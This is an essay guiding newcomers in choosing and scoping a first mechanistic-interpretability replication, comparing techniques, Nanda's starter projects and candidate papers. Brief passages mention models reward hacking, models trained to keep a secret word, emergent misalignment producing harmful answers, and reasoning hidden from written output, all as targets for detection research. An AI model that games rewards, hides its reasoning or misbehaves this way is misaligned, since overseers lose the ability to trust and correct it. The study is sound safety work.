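# Choosing and scoping a replication project for a first interpretability study

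## What a replication project is and what a first one teaches

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network produces its behaviour by examining its weights and internal activations. The weights are the numbers the network learns in training. An activation is the list of numbers it computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. Much research on language models looks only at inputs and outputs, but interpretability researchers also read the activations, change some of them, and observe the effect on the output. Researchers outside the companies that own closed models need an open-weight model for this, which is one whose weights anyone can download. Newcomers often begin with a replication project, in which they try to reproduce a published result.

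Many interpretability researchers used to aim for a complete, part-by-part account of a network, but the field's goals have recently changed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Researchers still use the basic techniques, and a first replication will probably involve one or two of the four below.

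### Four techniques

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. For example, to test whether activations differ when a model is cheating on a task, the researcher collects activations from runs with and without cheating, trains the probe to tell them apart, and tries it on runs it has not seen. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect such cheating as it happens. Nanda, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, called probes "really simple, really boring" and said that they work. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but beginners tend to miss that the network may not use it.

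Activation patching tests which activations a model uses to produce a behaviour, by replacing activations from one run with those from another. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and copy the activations at one layer and position from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, those activations were enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Repeating the swap at every layer and position gives a map of where the information travels. But *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) cites two earlier papers which found that patching results vary with how researchers alter the prompt, how they measure success and how many layers they patch together.

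A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Nanda has beginners build one for happiness as an exercise. They generate 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, average each set's activations at a middle layer, and subtract the sad average from the happy one. They then add the difference to the activations while the model writes. A second language model rates how happy the replies seem, and the ratings should go up.

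The last of the four, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, which are often interpretable. A well-known example comes from the cross-layer transcoder, a descendant of the SAE that covers several layers at once. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Opinion on SAEs is divided. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as a valuable tool, while Nanda thinks small refinements of the method were a fad and recommends SAEs mainly as one tool among several. The disagreement hardly matters for a first project, since a beginner only needs to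 use an SAE that somebody else has trained.

Researchers keep developing new methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models to turn an activation into a written description and back into an activation, and released versions for popular open models.

### Four kinds of work called replication

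Researchers do not use the terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" consistently. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) records that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, at one point swapped its definitions of the two. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a survey at a computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could accurately tell these two words and "repeatability" apart. Plainer names make the types of project easier to distinguish. A rerun uses the paper's original code, model and data. A reimplementation tests new code, written from the paper's description, on the same model and data. A transfer replication tests the paper's claim on a different model or dataset. An extension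 uses the paper's method or result to investigate a question the paper did not address.

An imagined paper shows why the difference matters. Its authors build a steering vector for formality at layer 12 of an open-weight model with two billion parameters. They test it on 100 prompts, and a second language model classifies 15 of the replies as formal without the vector and 80 with it. They conclude that a single direction controls formality in this model.

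Suppose a student reruns their code and also gets 80. She now knows that the released files produce the published number and that her machine is set up properly, but not that the conclusion is true or even that the code does what the paper describes. If the script added the vector at twice the stated strength, the rerun would still return 80. If she gets 60 or an error message instead, the most likely causes are a missing file, a changed software library or an unrecorded setting, none of which has much to do with formality. Such failures are common. Desai and colleagues cite an attempt to run the code behind 601 papers on computer systems, which succeeded for 32.3% of them with little time and no access to the authors, and for 54.0% with plenty of time and an author to ask.

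Chance can also spoil a rerun if the project involves training a network, as it does with toy models, which are very small networks that researchers train on artificial tasks to study them closely. A run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices. Desai and colleagues describe an experiment in which 16 training runs of a small image classifier that differed only in their seed ended with accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%.

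A rerun is much more useful when the student also checks the code and data. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repaired and reran the code of a paper about prompts that contradict a known fact, for instance by stating that Google developed the iPhone. According to the original paper, the dataset included only prompts that the model completed correctly without the contradiction. Dotsinski and colleagues found that, for the small model GPT-2, this was true of just 5,179 of 10,000. The main findings held after they filtered the data again, so the flaw mattered little, but they could not have learned this just by matching the published plots. Similarly, in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an automated evaluator read the write-ups and ran the code of 30 pieces of interpretability research, and found 51 issues that human reviewers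 had missed.

Reimplementing the formality paper would expose the doubled strength. The student writes her own script, adds the vector at the strength the paper gives, and gets 45. She cannot tell straight away why. She may have a bug, the paper may leave out a detail, or the authors may have made a mistake. For a beginner, a bug is the best guess, but it may not be the right one. Desai and colleagues cite a researcher who tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. If she had got 80, she would have good evidence that the written description is complete and that the result does not depend on a quirk of the original script. Desai and colleagues rank reimplementation above a rerun for that reason. It would not remove a fault in the design of the experiment, though. If the judging model wrongly rates long replies as formal,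 and the paper specifies that judge, her results will have the same error.

For a transfer replication, she moves to an eight-billion-parameter model from another developer. A count of 75 there would suggest that the finding isn't specific to the first model. A count of 20 would be harder to interpret, since the direction might sit at a different layer or the new model might need a stronger push. The original claim about the first model would still stand in either case. Desai and colleagues propose that findings from changed conditions should generally take precedence over those from plain reproduction, which seems right for claims about language models in general. Interpretability papers often make claims about only one or two models, and a failure on another model then helps show how widely the claim applies.

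Jacopin's own experiments are a good example. Using four open models, he tested the couplet result as three claims: that the intervention works at only one position in the text, that this position is the line break, and that features for the rhyme word are active there in advance. In all seven of his combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention had its effect at a single position. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, right beside the word about to be written, and the effect was strong enough to change the text in only two of the seven. He reproduced neither claim about the line break. He calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", and the caution is warranted. His models were at least hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, he had to find the features with a different method, and he cites other researchers who did reproduce rhyme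 planning in open models and argue that it emerges with scale.

Whether a student should expect a finding to hold in a new model depends on the kind of claim. Directions seem to transfer well. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports that, across five model families, directions carried from one open model into another through a learned map worked about as well as the second model's own. The student would rebuild her vector from scratch instead of mapping it, but the result gives her reason to think the new model has a direction to find. The study did not test SAE features or circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together. Claims about attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, seem less likely to transfer. When Dotsinski and colleagues moved from GPT-2 to the larger and newer Llama 3.1 8B, they found the heads far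 less specialised than the original paper had led them to expect.

An extension could finally reveal the faulty judge. The student tests whether the vector also makes replies longer, which the authors did not check. If it does, and the formal count falls to 20 when she compares only replies of equal length, then the paper's conclusion was wrong even though its numbers were right. Dotsinski and colleagues found a milder case of this. When they reworded the second half of each prompt as a question, so that the model could no longer simply repeat the sentence it had just read, the false statement had a much weaker effect. If an extension finds nothing, the student can't tell whether her new idea is wrong or her setup is broken unless she has already reproduced the original 80.

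### Where it falls in a newcomer's training

Nanda divides the training into three stages. The first covers the basics and should take at most a month. The newcomer codes a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), learns the core techniques well enough to program them, and gets used to one software library. He warns against spending months reading papers first. The second stage is two to four weeks of mini-projects, which are throwaway research projects of one to five days each, done to learn. After each one, the newcomer spends at least an hour working out what went wrong. The third stage is a series of one- to two-week sprints. The researcher reviews each sprint, then moves on to something else unless the project is going very well. Writing up work and coming up with ideas become serious concerns only in this stage.

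A first replication belongs among the mini-projects, where Nanda suggests replicating a key result and then extending it as one of the starter projects. One result from one paper is about the right size. The study by Dotsinski and colleagues, with five authors, three models and several extensions, is closer to a third-stage project.

The stages are based on a view of how people learn research. Nanda ranks the skills by how soon a learner finds out whether she did well, and advises practising the ones with the fastest feedback first. The right-hand column below compares a replication with his ranking.

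| Feedback comes within | Skills | How far a replication exercises them |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result | Constantly |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results | Concepts a good deal; exploration mostly when the result fails to appear; writing up only if the student chooses to |
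| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue or change course; recognising a bad idea before spending a project on it | Hardly in a rerun, more in a transfer or an extension |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | Very little, because the authors have already chosen the question |

The top row is good practice because the student can compare her result with a published number. In original research, a strange result may be a bug or a discovery, and it can take a long time to find out which. In a replication, a student who gets 45 when the paper reports 80 knows the same afternoon that something needs explaining. But the published number can also mislead her. Nanda lists noticing when a result does not support the claim that rests on it as one of the slow skills, and a student who gets exactly 80 has little reason to check whether her result supports the paper's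 claim.

Nanda regards the omission in the bottom row as an advantage at first. Learning to produce good ideas takes so long that he tells beginners to cheat by borrowing a question from a mentor or a paper. Experienced researchers disagree about how much working on borrowed questions helps develop the slower skills. The original authors have usually also picked the model, the measure and the comparison that would count as evidence, so a student who reruns their code makes none of these decisions. She starts making them in a transfer replication, where she has to work out what "layer 12" should mean in a model with a different number of layers, and which parts of the claim she can test separately.

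## Choosing the paper to replicate

The imagined formality paper would suit a beginner. It concerns one vector at one layer, and its conclusion depends on one comparison, 15 formal replies against 80. Few real papers are this compact. A typical interpretability paper introduces a method, tries it on several models, and supports three or four claims with plots, selected examples and statistics. The student therefore has to choose a result as well as a paper, and a large paper may still contain a good small project.

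Nanda thinks beginners worry about this choice too much. They cannot yet tell which project is best, and their first will probably be a poor pick anyway, so he tells them to start something and see what happens. That is sensible for a project lasting a few days, but with some papers a beginner would spend all of those days without getting a single result. An hour of checking will usually identify these papers.

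### What to check

A paper with fewer parts is a better choice, where a part is anything that could be wrong without the student noticing, such as a dataset, the rule for filtering it, a separately trained component, a numerical setting or a judging model. If she has a 90% chance of getting each part right the first time, independently of the others, a project with three parts has a 73% chance of working the first time, and one with ten parts has a 35% chance. When the bigger project fails, she also has more places to look for the mistake. Extra parts can hide a mistake in the original work too. Nanda's example is RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its developers believed that it relied on a meaningful steering vector, until other researchers found that a random vector worked just as well if it was large enough. In a small project, the student has time to swap out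 each part and see whether it matters.

The paper's central claim should include a number, because a claim without one is too easy to confirm. If a paper shows six examples of a feature that seems to respond to sarcasm, a replicator will also find six if she keeps looking. The number should preferably be an average over many prompts, since an effect on one prompt may not appear on the next.

She also has to be able to download the paper's model and fit it on her hardware. If the model is closed, she can only attempt a transfer replication, and Jacopin's work on the rhyming couplet shows how hard it is to interpret a failure in that case. Nanda warns that switching from one open model to another can also corrupt her results without her noticing, because each model family marks conversation turns differently and the wrong markers may make the model only slightly worse. She can avoid this by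 using the original model and the paper's formatted prompts.

Released code and data help even a student who plans to write her own script, because she can compare her intermediate values with the authors' and find the step where they diverge. Missing data is often a bigger problem than missing code. She may be able to write a steering script from a good description, but she cannot guess which 100 prompts the authors used. Released code often fails, as a study of 601 computer-systems papers showed, so she should run the smallest example in a paper's repository before committing to it.

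Speed matters because beginners learn by making many attempts. Nanda suggests aiming for a new plot every few minutes while exploring, and looking for a quicker alternative before running any experiment that takes more than half an hour. In a six-hour day, a student can run a five-minute experiment about seventy times but a three-hour experiment only twice, and a misplaced index may spoil both of those runs.

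Finally, the paper's technique should be worth learning even apart from its result. Nanda expects every newcomer to be able to write code to patch activations, train linear probes, use a ready-made SAE, and find the texts that most strongly activate a given neuron or feature. He treats steering vectors as a useful extra, along with direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component of a model pushes its output towards a particular word.

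The criteria can conflict. Older papers on small models tend to do well on every criterion except the last, while papers that introduce the newest techniques often have many parts and report their main results on closed models. Much of the disagreement about first projects is about how much weight to give the last criterion.

### Nanda's starter projects

In September 2025 Nanda suggested seven starter projects, only three of which begin by replicating a paper. In the other four, the beginner plays with something interesting and tries to explain it. Nanda considers this way of working less familiar and therefore worth practising. He admits that he tends to recommend his own work, because he knows it best.

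He puts *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* first, as practice in activation patching and steering vectors. He points out that follow-up projects vary a lot in difficulty. Students can reuse the same data to study a new model, but they have to make their own to study a new concept.

*The Geometry of Truth* studies linear probes that separate true statements from false ones. Nanda suggests rebuilding the probes on a more modern model, trying them in more interesting settings, and looking for cases that break them. This gives practice in probing, supervised learning, and making datasets, a skill beginners often underrate. If most of the true statements in a dataset are about well-known cities and most of the false ones are about obscure cities, a probe can score well by detecting how well known each city is.

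The third paper, *Thought Anchors*, studies reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. One of its methods is to delete a sentence from the chain, let the model continue from that point, and check how the rest changes. Nanda recommends the paper for learning to work with modern models and to call them through a paid API. The main difficulty is noise. If the model gives a certain answer in half of 100 fresh continuations, the standard error is five percentage points, so the student needs several hundred continuations for each sentence she tests to be confident of a ten-point change.

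Two of the exploratory projects are easy to turn into something like a replication. The first uses the "taboo" models released by Bartosz Cywiński, each of which he trained to keep a secret word. The beginner tries as many methods as she can to extract it. She might question the model, look for an SAE feature that reveals the word, or apply the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one and lists the words it makes most likely. Since the word is known, she can check immediately whether a method has worked. The second project uses models from research on emergent misalignment. Researchers found that when they trained a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, it also behaved badly in unrelated conversations. One group traced this to SAE features associated with film villains. A student could download such a model, measure how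 often it gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, and compare her figure with the published one. She could then try steering vectors, SAEs or fine-tuning.

The remaining two have no number to match. In one, the beginner uses the website Neuronpedia to draw an attribution graph for a small Gemma model. The graph estimates which features influenced which others on a given prompt. She forms a hypothesis from the graph and tests it by other means, such as changing the prompt. This teaches her to read the graphs and to doubt them, and she needs no hardware. In the other, she studies prompts where a model's written reasoning does not match how it reached its answer, and tries to work out what happened. Nanda lists open-ended exploration as the skill here. This project suits someone who has already completed a replication, because a complete beginner could not tell whether she was making progress.

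Nanda also names two types of paper to avoid. Some need too much computing power, such as any that involve training cross-layer transcoders. These are large because they predict the outputs of several layers at once, and the student would have to run a great deal of text through the model before she could tell whether the training had worked. Others are too technical, such as *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which places SAEs at many points in a model, uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to a behaviour, and accounts separately for whatever the SAEs fail to capture. A beginner who gets the wrong circuit could have made a mistake in any of these steps. The warning doesn't apply to using components that other people have trained and released, such as the transcoders behind the Neuronpedia graphs.

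### Toy models and fads

In an older reading list, Nanda recommended *Toy Models of Superposition* as a good paper for a first project. Its models are tiny and train quickly, its core results should be easy to replicate, and it comes with a notebook and a list of follow-up questions. He suggested his own study of a small network that learns modular addition for similar reasons, though he conceded that its techniques did not generalise much. By 2025 he had stopped recommending research on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks. He argues that researchers already know such models are sometimes interpretable, and that detailed findings about models this artificial are of little use for understanding real ones.

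Nanda counts two other lines of work as fads. One is the search for circuits by intervening on a model's components. The best-known example is a study of indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The study found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Nanda complains that such discoveries seldom led to further progress, because a single head or layer often does several unrelated jobs. The other fad is papers that made small improvements to SAEs or applied them to yet another task.

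These opinions seem to rule out many of the papers that are easiest to replicate, but Nanda does not apply them to a newcomer's first projects. He deliberately leaves the subject of fads until after the mini-projects, and says that novelty should not matter in work that the student will throw away. Replicating work from a line of research that is a dead end for the field can still be a good exercise if it teaches a skill that is useful elsewhere. Replicating one activation-patching plot from the study of indirect object identification meets that condition, since Nanda still thinks patching is worth learning, but reproducing all 26 heads would take far longer and teach little more.

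The case for toy models is harder to settle, and it helps to look at what the student would do. The first result in *Toy Models of Superposition* concerns a network that has to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The input *x* is a list of five numbers, most of them usually zero. The network multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get two numbers, and reconstructs the input as

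x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where *b* is a list of learned offsets and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If features are present most of the time, the trained network keeps the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and drops the rest. If features are rare enough, it keeps all five and arranges them roughly as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31, so each feature produces a false signal of about a third of its strength in its neighbours. The network can tolerate this because two features seldom occur together. Packing in more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it is the reason why researchers thought they needed SAEs in the first place.

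"Toy Models of Superposition" works well as an exercise. The student can plot every weight on one sheet of paper. Because she chooses the features herself, she knows the right answer, which nobody knows for a language model. A run takes seconds, so she can repeat it with twenty seeds and see how often the pentagon fails to form by chance. Nanda's objection to algorithmic tasks does not strictly apply, since the network learns to compress random numbers, but the task is just as artificial.

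On the other hand, a toy model gives the student no practice with prompts, tokenisers, conversation formats or judging models, which cause many of the problems in language-model projects. That seems a good reason to keep the exercise short. A day or two on a toy model is worthwhile if the student has never trained a network or finds superposition hard to picture. If she is comfortable with both, she should go straight to a language model.

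### Targets for late 2026

Nanda's list is more than a year old, and researchers have since released several tools that turn activations into words. Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026 makes these tools more attractive to learn. One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only a model's output may miss more. Another reason is the growing need to find out why a model did something it should not have done. Detecting unwritten reasoning and explaining misbehavior both call for ways of reading activations directly, such as probes and the new tools, and neither requires a complete circuit.

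For a first project, though, this should only decide between papers that are otherwise equally suitable. Anthropic's priorities shifted substantially within a year, and a mini-project takes only a week. Probing would be worth learning however those priorities had changed.

The natural language autoencoder is the most striking of the new tools and the hardest to use as a first target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure how much of the variation in a set of activations is preserved when the activations are turned into text and then reconstructed from it. A score of 0 means the text is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect recovery. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A student could compute this score for one of the released autoencoders on fresh text, which would be a tidy project with a measurable result. But the score does not measure whether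 the descriptions are true. In some early training runs, it rose while the descriptions degenerated into garbled text. The finished autoencoders also invent details, such as naming a particular king when the passage mentions only his dynasty.

A student would do better to test one of the paper's more modest claims than to replicate its rhyming experiment, which looks more exciting. The claim is that details are more likely to be true if they recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. To test it, she needs only passages that she has read herself and a tally of right and wrong details. In the rhyming experiment, the researchers took the description of an activation at the line break after "grab it", changed the rabbit in it to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. The steering made Claude Opus 4.6 end the couplet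 with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" only about half the time. If the student tried this on an open model, she would be attempting a transfer replication of an effect that Jacopin failed to find at the line break in four open models. If nothing happened, she could not tell whether the tool, her code or the model was responsible.

The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it as a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent things in the same way as the last layer, which is often wrong. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference by measuring how a small change to an activation *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* would alter the last layer at that position and every later one, and averaging over many texts:

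J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by J(ℓ) and applies the model's usual final step, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation tends to make the model output, now or later in the text. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* gives the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight, but the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, the student has found an intermediate step.

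Several people have already repeated the method on open models, so a beginner has plenty to compare her work with. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) describes a replication, done with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, that fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 short texts instead of the original 1,000, and reports that it was cheap and easy. In the original paper's tests, ten texts did almost as well. Anthropic has released reference code, which *jspace lenses*, a collection of lenses for five open models, credits as its starting point. *JLence* is a laptop reproduction for models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, by someone who believed no public code existed and wrote a few hundred lines from the description. The best number to aim for comes from *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, whose code reproduces the published lens for Qwen3.5-4B with a cosine of 0.9984 across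 12 words, where 1 would mean identical directions.

That number covers only fitting the lens. The title claim, that models have something like the "global workspace" of certain theories of consciousness, rests on many experiments and is far too big for a first replication. Even a single experiment may come out differently on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the country that makes champagne, and swapped either the direction for an intermediate step, such as "France", or the direction for a final answer, such as "Paris". The intermediate swap had much more effect in the middle layers, which suggests that the model takes two steps. When the reviewer tried this on Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts. A beginner is therefore better off only reading activations at first and leaving the swaps for later.

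The lens's usefulness is also somewhat uncertain. The reviewer rates it as comparable to SAEs, good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them. A commenter on the review used a released lens to detect when a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a crude method based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the margin the commenter had set in advance. A student who wants to go further after fitting her own lens can try the improved version that Anthropic published in October 2026, which fits into the same code.

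### How often student replications succeed

No one seems to have counted how often beginners' replications succeed in interpretability. The closest record is from psychology, where *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) analysed 176 replications from a graduate methods course at Stanford. Each student had ten weeks to choose a published experiment, rebuild it, register an analysis plan, collect data and write a report. The teaching staff and one of the researchers rated the outcomes, and on average they judged 49% successful. A stricter test was possible for 136 projects. Only 61 of them (45%) gave a result within the range predicted from the original study, compared with the roughly 95% expected if both studies were measuring the same thing.

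Some types of study replicated more successfully than others. Experiments in which each participant went through every condition had an average success score of 0.65, compared with 0.36 for those that gave different conditions to different people. Studies with several versions of their material scored 0.59, compared with 0.36 for those that relied on a single scenario. Cognitive psychology studies scored 0.58 and social psychology studies 0.36. Studies with larger original effects also tended to replicate more successfully. Students were less successful when they moved a laboratory experiment online. Open data was weakly associated with success, and open materials hardly at all.

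Boyce and colleagues warn against treating these features as causes, since nobody assigned them at random and many occur together. When they analysed the features jointly, having each participant do every condition and having a large effect stood out, but even those estimates were very uncertain.

The preference for large effects should carry over to interpretability, because a slightly wrong setting may erase a rise from 15 formal replies to 22 but can leave a rise from 15 to 80 visible. The suspicion of single scenarios should also carry over, and here it applies to findings that rest on one prompt, like the couplet about the carrot. Moving an experiment online resembles moving it to a new model, because both add differences that the original authors never tested. Having each participant do every condition is a less useful guide, because most interpretability experiments already compare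 the same prompt with and without an intervention, so this feature would hardly distinguish candidate papers.

The 49% does not carry over to interpretability. Psychology students have to recruit people, who vary and cost money, and the typical replication in the course had 86% of the original number of participants. An interpretability student can download exactly the same model and run a thousand more prompts at little cost, so bad luck with the sample should explain fewer of her failures, and bugs and unrecorded settings will explain more. The 63.5% success rate that one researcher had with machine-learning papers is probably a better guide, though he was not a beginner. Another finding relevant to newcomers in any field is that the Stanford students generally expected to succeed, yet nobody could explain many, perhaps most, of the failures.

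### Three candidates scored

The table scores three papers from 0 to 2 on each criterion. To be fair to the larger papers, it scores only one small result from each. For *The Geometry of Truth*, that result is how accurately a probe trained on statements about one topic classifies statements about another. For the Jacobian lens, it is fitting a lens to Qwen3.5-4B and comparing it with the published one. For *Toy Models of Superposition*, it is the pentagon.

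| Criterion | *The Geometry of Truth* | Gurnee and colleagues | *Toy Models of Superposition* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few moving parts | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Central claim with a number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Downloadable model | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Released code and data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Experiments finish in minutes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Technique worth learning | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 9 |

None of these papers has an ideal claim to replicate. The truth-probe paper combines several kinds of evidence, so the student has to decide which accuracy figure to match. The cosine for the Jacobian lens shows that the code is right but doesn't test any of the original paper's conclusions. The toy-model paper presents the pentagon as a picture, so the student has to supply the 72° angle herself.

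The Jacobian lens loses a point for moving parts because it involves small choices that are easy to get wrong, such as whether to average within each text before averaging across texts. It loses another because the main experiments used Claude, and a third for speed because fitting requires, for each text, a separate backward pass through the network for every one of the thousands of numbers in an activation. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a public demonstration, treats fitting as a job to leave running. With a ready-made lens the readings take seconds, so a student who skipped the fitting would score higher on speed but lose her number. The lens is also too new for anyone to know whether researchers will still use it in two years. The toy model gets 0 for technique because she will not need to train a five-feature network again, even if she remembers the idea of superposition.

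The totals weight every criterion equally, which is arbitrary, and a student should adjust them to what she already knows. If she has trained a dozen probes, she would learn little from replicating *The Geometry of Truth*, and the Jacobian lens becomes the better choice. A single zero can also rule out a paper whatever its total, as when the model will not fit on her machine. For someone who has just finished the basics and can run a model of a few billion parameters, the truth probes are the best first project of the three.

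## Reproducing faithfully or extending at once

Once the student has chosen a paper, she has to decide how much of it to reproduce before trying something of her own. With the formality paper, she could rebuild everything from the 100 prompts to the judging model. She could reproduce only the main comparison, 15 formal replies against 80, and then ask a new question. Or she could download the authors' script and start on the new question right away. Experienced people defend each choice, mostly by drawing on their own careers, and a few courses that teach through replication add some evidence.

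### Three positions

*Why Can't I Reproduce Their Results?* (2020), an essay by a computer-graphics researcher, makes the best case for close reproduction. It calls reproducing papers "the learning-by-rote of academia" and argues that a beginner only needs to become familiar enough with the work that her next attempt is less frightening, even if this one fails. Authors leave out most of the details of a complicated system because a full description would be unreadable, and she learns those details by supplying them herself.

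The essay recommends releasing code but warns students about relying on it. Having the code makes a small new experiment look easy, but changing a badly written program can be harder than starting again. The essay's author once heard from a master's student who had built his project on the author's released code and tangled it so badly that he could neither finish nor start over. The essay does not insist that a student reproduce every experiment in a paper, but if the learning is in the details, she learns more by rebuilding more of them.

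Nanda recommends replicating one key result and then extending it. He gives little argument for this beyond calling it a classic, but it fits his other advice. He tells newcomers to leave a throwaway project once they are no longer learning much from it, and a student whose code has already reproduced three of a paper's plots will learn little from the fourth. Extending the result gives her a question of her own without having to invent one from scratch.

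In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz (2018) suggests that people who want to improve at both engineering and research skip the reproduction. He thinks they should read papers until they find an interesting one with clean code, then implement an extension to it. He came to this view after spending eight months of his spare time reproducing a paper.

### What Rahtz learned

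Rahtz had seen several people recommend reproducing papers as a way to improve at machine learning. He chose a paper by OpenAI and DeepMind on training an agent from human feedback instead of a programmed reward. He enjoyed the project and got it working, but his verdict was mixed.

His engineering improved a lot. He became more confident at recognising common mistakes in reinforcement learning code, his way of working got much better, and he learned about running a program across many machines. He felt that his research ability had not improved much, though that "is, in retrospect, what I was actually aiming for". He came to think that the hard part of research is finding ideas that are interesting but also concrete and tractable. That takes a large stock of concepts and good taste, and he suspected he would have gained more of both by reading influential papers and writing critiques of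 them.

This verdict depends partly on how slow his experiments were. A training run could take ten hours, so he could not find bugs by trying one fix after another. He learned to keep a detailed log and to think for a long time before each run, once for several days. An interpretability student whose experiment takes five minutes has less need of these habits. As Rahtz points out, when feedback is fast, it is often quicker to test the first idea than to reason about it. The student will learn less about planning long runs, but she will learn everything else much faster.

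His complaint about research ability doesn't depend on how long a replication takes. A student who reproduces someone else's experiment in an afternoon gets no more practice at inventing experiments than one who takes eight months, so this part of the verdict should hold in interpretability too.

This is less discouraging than it sounds, because Rahtz uses "research ability" mainly to mean having ideas, and his account shows him practising other research skills. At one point he found that feeding the network the difference between video frames, instead of the frames themselves, helped far more than it should have. He asked why and realised that subtracting frames removed the background, which gave him his first hint of a mistake in how he scaled the data. Nanda would count that as interpreting a result and choosing the next experiment. Nanda also puts having ideas last among the skills to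 learn, so a newcomer who follows his order loses little if her first replication doesn't teach that skill.

Short experiments weaken the case for going straight to an extension. Rahtz was comparing an extension with a reproduction that had used up all his time. An interpretability student may be able to reproduce one result in a day or two and still have most of the week for her own question.

### Evidence from courses

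In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, Lučić (2022) describes a master's course at the University of Amsterdam that teaches fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency in AI by having students reproduce papers. Students take it after four machine learning courses and work full time for a month in groups of three or four. They choose from 10 to 15 papers that staff have already checked. Each paper must have at least one public dataset, experiments that run on a single GPU, and a method small enough for a group to reimplement within the month. Teaching assistants read the papers beforehand, meet the groups twice a week, and comment on a draft report halfway through.

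Each group hands in a report, its code and a presentation. The report follows the form of a research paper but also covers what was difficult to implement and any correspondence with the original authors. The code comes with a notebook containing all the results and a file for installing the right software. If the original authors have already released their code, the staff ask the group to think about an extension.

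In its second year the course entered the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which reviews replication reports and publishes the best. The staff added 5% to the grade of any group that submitted, and 30 of the 32 groups did. Nine of the 23 reports the challenge accepted came from the course. By the third year, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Successful FACT AI course leads to student awards* (2022), the replication assignment determined the students' grades and its reports went on to the challenge. That year the course produced 21 of the 43 accepted papers, and its students won the best paper award and two of the four outstanding paper awards.

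These are impressive results for first-year master's students, but they don't show how much the students learned, or even how often the course's entries succeeded. According to Sinha (2023), the challenge received 102 reports that year, so it accepted 42% overall. Lučić does not say how many of them came from Amsterdam. If it was 30 again, the course had a 70% success rate, but if it was 50, its students did no better than average.

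Even a high rate would describe only the finished reports. Experienced staff had picked the papers and helped with the code, and nobody compared the students with a similar group who spent the month on extensions or on their own questions. The reviewers also had their own preferences, rejecting some reports for reproducing only a small part of the original and others for offering no new insight. Lučić believes the extensions explain why the course did well, which suggests that combining replication with extension makes a good report.

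The students' comments come closer to evidence of learning. In the first year, 79 of 149 students filled in the evaluation, and about two thirds of them were satisfied with the course overall. Several wrote that it had made them more critical of published papers. One said they used to accept a paper's content easily but no longer would. These comments were selected, but they describe a change in judgement as well as in programming, and the change seems to have come from seeing published results fail to reproduce.

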